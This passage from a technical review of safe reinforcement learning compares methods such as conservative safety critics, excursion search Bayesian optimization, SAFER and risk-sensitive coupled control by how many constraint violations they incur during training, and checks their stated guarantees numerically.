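| Circle2D, hardest level (5) | TRPO-Lagrangian | 9.0 | about 210,000 | 0.19 |
| Point Goal (25) | CPO | 42.6 | about 100,000 | 0.19 |
| Point Circle (25) | TRPO-Lagrangian | 74.7 | about 1.7 million | 0.58 |
| Point Circle (25) | SAC-Lagrangian | 182.4 | about 3.3 million | 0.21 |

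WCSAC, an algorithm that limits the average cost of the worst episodes, finished Circle2D with an almost perfectly safe policy, while CPO's policy exceeded the limit. Yet the two algorithms committed about the same number of violations during training, and WCSAC's lasted longer. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC of the three because it took a short route straight through the forbidden zone. Nine unsafe steps in a 50-step episode give an EMCC of only 0.18.

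On Point Goal, CPO had the lowest cost rate of the five algorithms tested, but its final policy exceeded the limit. The worst half of its test episodes averaged 85 violations, so the other half must have had none.

On Point Circle, SAC-Lagrangian committed about twice as many violations as TRPO-Lagrangian but had a much lower EMCC. Eckel and colleagues treat the lower EMCC as evidence that SAC-Lagrangian explored more safely. Part of the difference in EMCC may come from batch size, because TRPO-Lagrangian collected 20 episodes per batch and SAC-Lagrangian only one, and the highest of 20 values tends to be higher than a single value.

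A low cost per episode can also mean that the episodes were short. On a running task where some episodes ended early, TRPO-Lagrangian at first had a lower cost per episode than a rival algorithm, but its episodes were much shorter and its EMCC was higher.

Only the total number of violations shows whether an agent stayed within its violation budget. EMCC gives almost no information about the delivery robot, because a fall ends the trip, so no run of violations can be longer than one step.

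### Benchmark limits compared with a small budget

The Circle2D limit is five violations per 50-step episode, or a tenth of all steps. Training lasts a million steps, or 20,000 episodes, so an agent that stayed exactly at the limit would commit 100,000 violations. The five algorithms committed between 70,000 and 240,000, depending on the algorithm and the difficulty level. On the three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, where training lasted ten million steps, the totals ranged from about 100,000 to more than seven million.

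Experiments in Safety-Gymnasium usually set a limit of 25 violations per episode, which is more than 80,000 times the average allowed by a budget of three in 10,000 episodes. Doing well under such a limit shows that an algorithm can reduce frequent violations, but the algorithm has had many to learn from.

### Conservative safety critics

Bharadhwaj and colleagues designed their 2020 method for an agent whose only safety information is a failure indicator. Their safety critic deliberately overestimates the probability of failure, to counteract the tendency of critics to miss rare dangers. Training minimises

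α × (average prediction for recorded actions − average prediction for the current policy's actions) + prediction error.

The prediction error measures how far the critic's estimates are from its usual bootstrapped targets. The part in brackets raises the predicted risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions already in the data. When the policy chooses the same actions as before, the two averages cancel out. When it favours an action that is rare in the data, that action's predicted risk goes up, so the agent treats unfamiliar actions as more dangerous. The weight α sets the strength of this effect, but values of 0.05, 0.5 and 5 gave nearly the same performance.

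Before each step, the agent samples an action from its policy and asks the critic for the risk. It takes the action only if the estimate is at most

(1 − γ) × (d − recent failure rate),

where d is the cost limit, here the highest permitted probability of failure. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 0.03 and a recent failure rate of 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. If the estimate is too high, the agent samples again, up to 100 times. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.

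Choosing the lowest of up to 100 risk estimates introduces the selection bias that Gao and colleagues describe, but a critic that overestimates risk offsets some of it.

The researchers tested the method on five simulated tasks, with episodes of up to 500 steps:

- A simple point-like robot had to cross a maze with traps. It failed after spending 25 steps in traps.
- A car with more complicated steering had to do the same.
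- A robot arm had to push an upright block across a table without toppling it.
- The same arm had to push a block without letting it leave a marked area.
- A four-legged robot had to walk without falling. It started with a controller that could already keep it standing.

In the trap tasks, the indicator stays at 0 for the first 24 steps inside a trap, so the agent gets no warning that failure is close. The researchers also tried a signal that flagged every step in a trap, and they call that version strictly easier.

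The method reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, and it earned similar or higher rewards. The paper plots total failures as curves but does not state the totals, so a 50% reduction could mean five failures instead of ten, or 500 instead of 1,000. It does state that the failure rate dropped below the limit after about 500 episodes. If the rate averages more than 0.03 over 500 episodes, the agent fails more than 15 times, which is more than five times the delivery robot's budget. Even with a limit of zero, the agents failed "quite a few" times, because the critic was inaccurate early in training.

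### Testing the guarantee

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the failure probability after each policy update. With high probability, it is at most

d + sampling error − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) × γ × A/(1 − γ)².

Here δ is the limit on how much the policy may change in one update, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A, the largest expected safety advantage, is the most that the new policy's choice of action changes the expected risk in any state. Δ is the critic's average overestimate of this advantage.

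The experiments used γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01. The last term is then

0.141 × 0.99 × A/0.0001 ≈ 1,400 × A.

If A is 0.001, this term alone is 1.4, which makes the bound useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The term adds less than one percentage point only if A is below 0.000007.

The overestimate lowers the bound by 100 × Δ, which is meant to cancel the last term. To do that, Δ must be at least about 14 times as large as A. The researchers assume the worst case, A = 2, which requires an overestimate of more than 28. But they also cap the critic's predictions at 1, so it cannot overestimate an advantage by nearly that much. A more realistic overestimate of 0.1 would cancel the term only if A were at most about 0.007. The bound therefore explains why overestimating risk and making small updates should help, but it does not guarantee a low failure rate with these settings.

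A further theorem shows that if the designer tightens the limit over time, the total number of failures grows roughly as √(SAT), where S is the number of states, A is now the number of actions, and T is the number of steps. For 20 states, four actions and a million steps, this is about 8,900 failures, ignoring constant factors. The proof also relies on the overestimate cancelling the last term of the earlier bound.

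### Deciding when to risk a failure

*Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (Marco, von Rohr and colleagues, 2020) treats B as the number of failures allowed over the whole learning run. One of its examples is an industrial drill, whose owner may accept a few broken drill bits during testing in order to find settings that drill faster.

The method uses Bayesian optimization, which tunes a small number of settings by running a complete trial with each combination it tries. From the results, a statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts how untried settings will perform and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. The predictions rely on the assumption that similar settings give similar results.

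Before every trial, the method sets a required probability of safety, ρ. It raises ρ after a failure and otherwise lets it drift down. To do this, it converts ρ to a number z on the scale of the standard normal distribution, and updates it by

z ← z + f × (z_safe − z)/(failures left) + (z_risk − z) × (failures left)/(2 × trials left).

Here f is 1 after a failure and 0 otherwise, z_safe corresponds to a 99% probability of safety, and z_risk corresponds to 1%. A new failure raises ρ more when fewer permitted failures are left. When few trials are left, ρ falls faster after each safe trial, so the method can use permitted failures that would otherwise go unused.

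Suppose a learner may fail three times in 100 trials. The method starts with ρ at 10%. If the first trial fails, ρ rises to about 70%. If the second also fails, it rises to about 99%.

When ρ is above 50%, the method considers only settings whose probability of being safe is at least ρ. When ρ is lower, it multiplies each setting's expected usefulness by its probability of being safe and picks the setting with the highest product. This rule is riskier because it may pick a promising setting far from any known to be safe. The method also uses this rule until it has found its first safe setting, so it does not need a known safe policy.

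Once the budget is used up, the method fixes ρ at 99%. If 50 trials remain and each has a 1% chance of failing, the learner has a 39% chance of exceeding the budget. It can be sure of staying within the budget only if it stops running trials.

Marco and colleagues ran four tests, all on a computer. The first two used standard mathematical test functions with artificial unsafe regions.

| Test | Settings tuned | Trials allowed | Failures allowed |
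|---|---|---|---|
| Hartman function | 6 | 100 | 10 |
| Michalewicz function | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Compressing a neural network | 3 | 20 | 5 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 100 | 15 |

Excursion search found better solutions on average than two other constrained Bayesian optimization methods that ignore how many failures are left. On the Hartman function, its best safe result was 0.09 from the optimum on average, compared with 0.14 and 0.33 for the others. In the compression test, a trial failed if the network took up more than 15 kilobytes. The best network took up 12.4 kilobytes and misclassified 0.76% of handwritten digits.

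The budget of ten failures was too small for the Michalewicz function. Excursion search averaged 90% safe trials on the Hartman function but only 28% on the Michalewicz function. A run that completes 100 trials with at most ten failures has at least 90% safe trials, so most of the Michalewicz runs must have stopped early or exceeded the budget. Their average distance from the optimum was 0.70, only slightly better than the 0.74 and 0.75 of the other methods.

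These small budgets also depend on more information than a yes/no label provides. The method models the numerical value of each constraint, such as the size of the network in kilobytes, so even a safe trial shows how close the limit is. And it tunes at most ten settings, while a neural network policy has thousands or millions of adjustable weights.

### When a failed trial returns no score

Bayesian optimization has a closer equivalent to a violation indicator, called a crash constraint, which Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) describe in their review, *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*. Each trial returns a yes/no signal for success, and a performance score only if it succeeds. For example, an operator may have to stop an unstable robot before it completes the task. The learner then receives a failure signal for the settings it tried, but no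 measure of how badly they failed.

The simplest remedy is to give every failed trial the same bad score. This creates a sudden jump in score between successful and failed settings, which a Gaussian process models poorly because it is designed to model smooth changes. The designer may need considerable expertise to choose a score that avoids the jump. Some researchers instead use the measurements taken before the failure.

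In 2022, Stenger and Abel proposed another remedy, which assigns each failed trial an invented score based on a pessimistic prediction from the model. This steers the search away from the failed settings without an extreme penalty. Researchers have since combined the method with several other forms of Bayesian optimization.

A learner can also train a separate classifier to predict which settings will crash, but this adds another model to tune. Marco's group in 2021 and Wang and Li in 2024 introduced Gaussian process models that learn from both scores and yes/no labels. These models can use a crash as evidence about nearby settings even though the crash has no score.

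In safe Bayesian optimization, the learner starts from settings known to be safe and expands outwards, aiming to avoid all failures. Researchers have used this approach on real quadrotors, legged robots and other machines. Its guarantees depend on how accurate the model's uncertainty estimates are, and Stenger and colleagues note that most practical applications use a fixed margin of two or three standard deviations, which often invalidates the theory. Even with a correct model, a setting exactly at the edge of a two-standard-deviation margin has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. Wischnewski and colleagues reported safety violations caused by wrongly specified model parameters.

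### What earlier data and skills save

An agent can also get examples of danger before violations start to count against its budget. Bharadhwaj and colleagues gave their car 1,000 recorded steps, each labelled by whether the car was inside a trap. These examples lowered the failure rate for every method they tested, and lowered it most for the conservative critic. Somebody has to provide the labels, but a person who can see the traps on a map can do this without driving into them.

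*SAFER* (Slack, Chow and colleagues, 2022) reuses experience from other tasks. The researchers built 40 simulated tasks inspired by the game Operation, in which a robot arm must lift an object out of a container without touching the sides. A scripted controller first collected a million steps, each labelled for safety and success.

SAFER learns a set of skills from these data. A neural network converts an abstract command into an arm movement, and training makes safe movements more likely and unsafe ones less likely. The network also summarises recent camera images to take account of the current surroundings. Commands near zero produce the network's most likely movements, so the researchers lower the maximum command size until at most 15% of the recorded actions corresponding to the allowed commands are unsafe. For a new task, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm then learns which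 commands to give. It receives only the task reward, so the agent learns nothing directly about safety from its violations on the new task.

The table compares SAFER with soft actor-critic (SAC) learning from scratch and with PARROT, an earlier method that learns skills only from good examples. Each entry shows the average number of violations over 50,000 training steps, then the success rate.

| Task | SAC from scratch | PARROT | SAFER |
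|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,045; 0% | 6,332; 0% | 610; 21% |
| 2 | 876; 0% | 307; 13% | 51; 87% |
| 3 | 1,055; 0% | 13; 26% | 10; 89% |
| 4 | 2,736; 0% | 541; 16% | 455; 28% |
| 5 | 2,188; 0% | 2,414; 34% | 1,707; 54% |
| 6 | 756; 2% | 932; 6% | 7; 83% |

On the sixth task, SAFER reduced the average from 756 violations to seven. The standard deviation was nine, so some training runs may have stayed within a budget of three. But the benefit varied widely between tasks, and SAFER still had 1,707 violations on the fifth. On the third and fourth, its advantage over PARROT was small compared with the variation between runs.

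Skills learned earlier can also make an agent less safe. On three of the six tasks, PARROT committed more violations than the agent that started from scratch. Slack and colleagues explain that a model trained only on good examples may assign a high probability to unsafe actions, because it has never seen any and its behavior on them is unpredictable.

SAFER's low totals do not include the violations in its million recorded steps. This is reasonable if those violations happened in a simulator or if the recordings already existed. But if a real robot had to make the recordings, it could use up its few permitted violations long before starting the new task. The researchers acknowledge that their method may have trouble learning safety rules when no unsafe examples exist and none can be simulated.

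### Recent results during training

Several methods from 2025 and 2026, including SOOPER, COX-Q and MICE, reduce violations during learning, but researchers have mostly measured them against limits on average cost. The number of individual violations can still be high, as in Mani and colleagues' pen-turning task, where every algorithm dropped the pen thousands of times.

*Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) aims for a final policy that never violates the constraint. Its agent has two controllers that act together. The regular controller tries to complete the task at low cost, and the emergency controller tries to keep the system in a safe state whatever the regular controller does.

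The emergency controller maximises a long-run survival factor, Λ. The probability of staying safe for n steps shrinks roughly as Λⁿ. If Λ is 0.99, the system has about a 37% chance of staying safe for 100 steps, and if Λ is 1, some policy can keep it safe forever.

The controller can learn from a yes/no signal. After each step, it moves its value for the chosen actions towards zero if the next state is unsafe. If the next state is safe, it moves the value towards that state's value divided by a reference value, which keeps the numbers on a stable scale. The value of a state assumes the best emergency action against the worst regular action. Meanwhile, the regular controller learns more slowly and gives more weight to next states from which the system is likely to survive for a long time.

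Lin and colleagues prove that the emergency controller's values converge. If every safe state has an emergency action that prevents all violations, the policy the controller eventually reaches never leaves the safe states. This guarantee applies in the limit of infinite training, with exploration switched off afterwards. It does not cover violations during training or the policy after a finite number of steps.

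They trained each method 100 times on a 5 × 5 grid with three unsafe cells and 100 times on a simplified car task with 169 safe states. The new method's final policies had zero probability of a violation within 60 decisions, while two earlier methods violated the constraint often and reached the goal less reliably. The car task does not meet one of the theorem's assumptions, so the theory does not explain the result on that task.

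The tests also supply the protective action, so the agent has to learn when to use it but not how to avoid danger. The emergency controller chooses between two modes, Normal and Shield. In the grid, Shield keeps the agent in its cell whenever a move would take it into an unsafe one.

The researchers evaluated saved policies without exploration and did not count violations during training. A rough estimate is possible for the grid, where training lasted 150,000 steps. The agent picks an emergency mode at random on 10% of steps, so it uses Normal on at least 5% of steps, or about 7,500. The shortest safe path to the goal has eight moves, and at least one is beside an unsafe cell. There, an agent using Normal has about a 10% chance of slipping into the unsafe cell. Even an agent that used Shield whenever it was not exploring would commit about 90 violations (7,500 × 1/8 × 0.1). The convergence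 proof requires the agent to keep trying every combination of actions in every safe state, so the total would keep rising as long as training continued.
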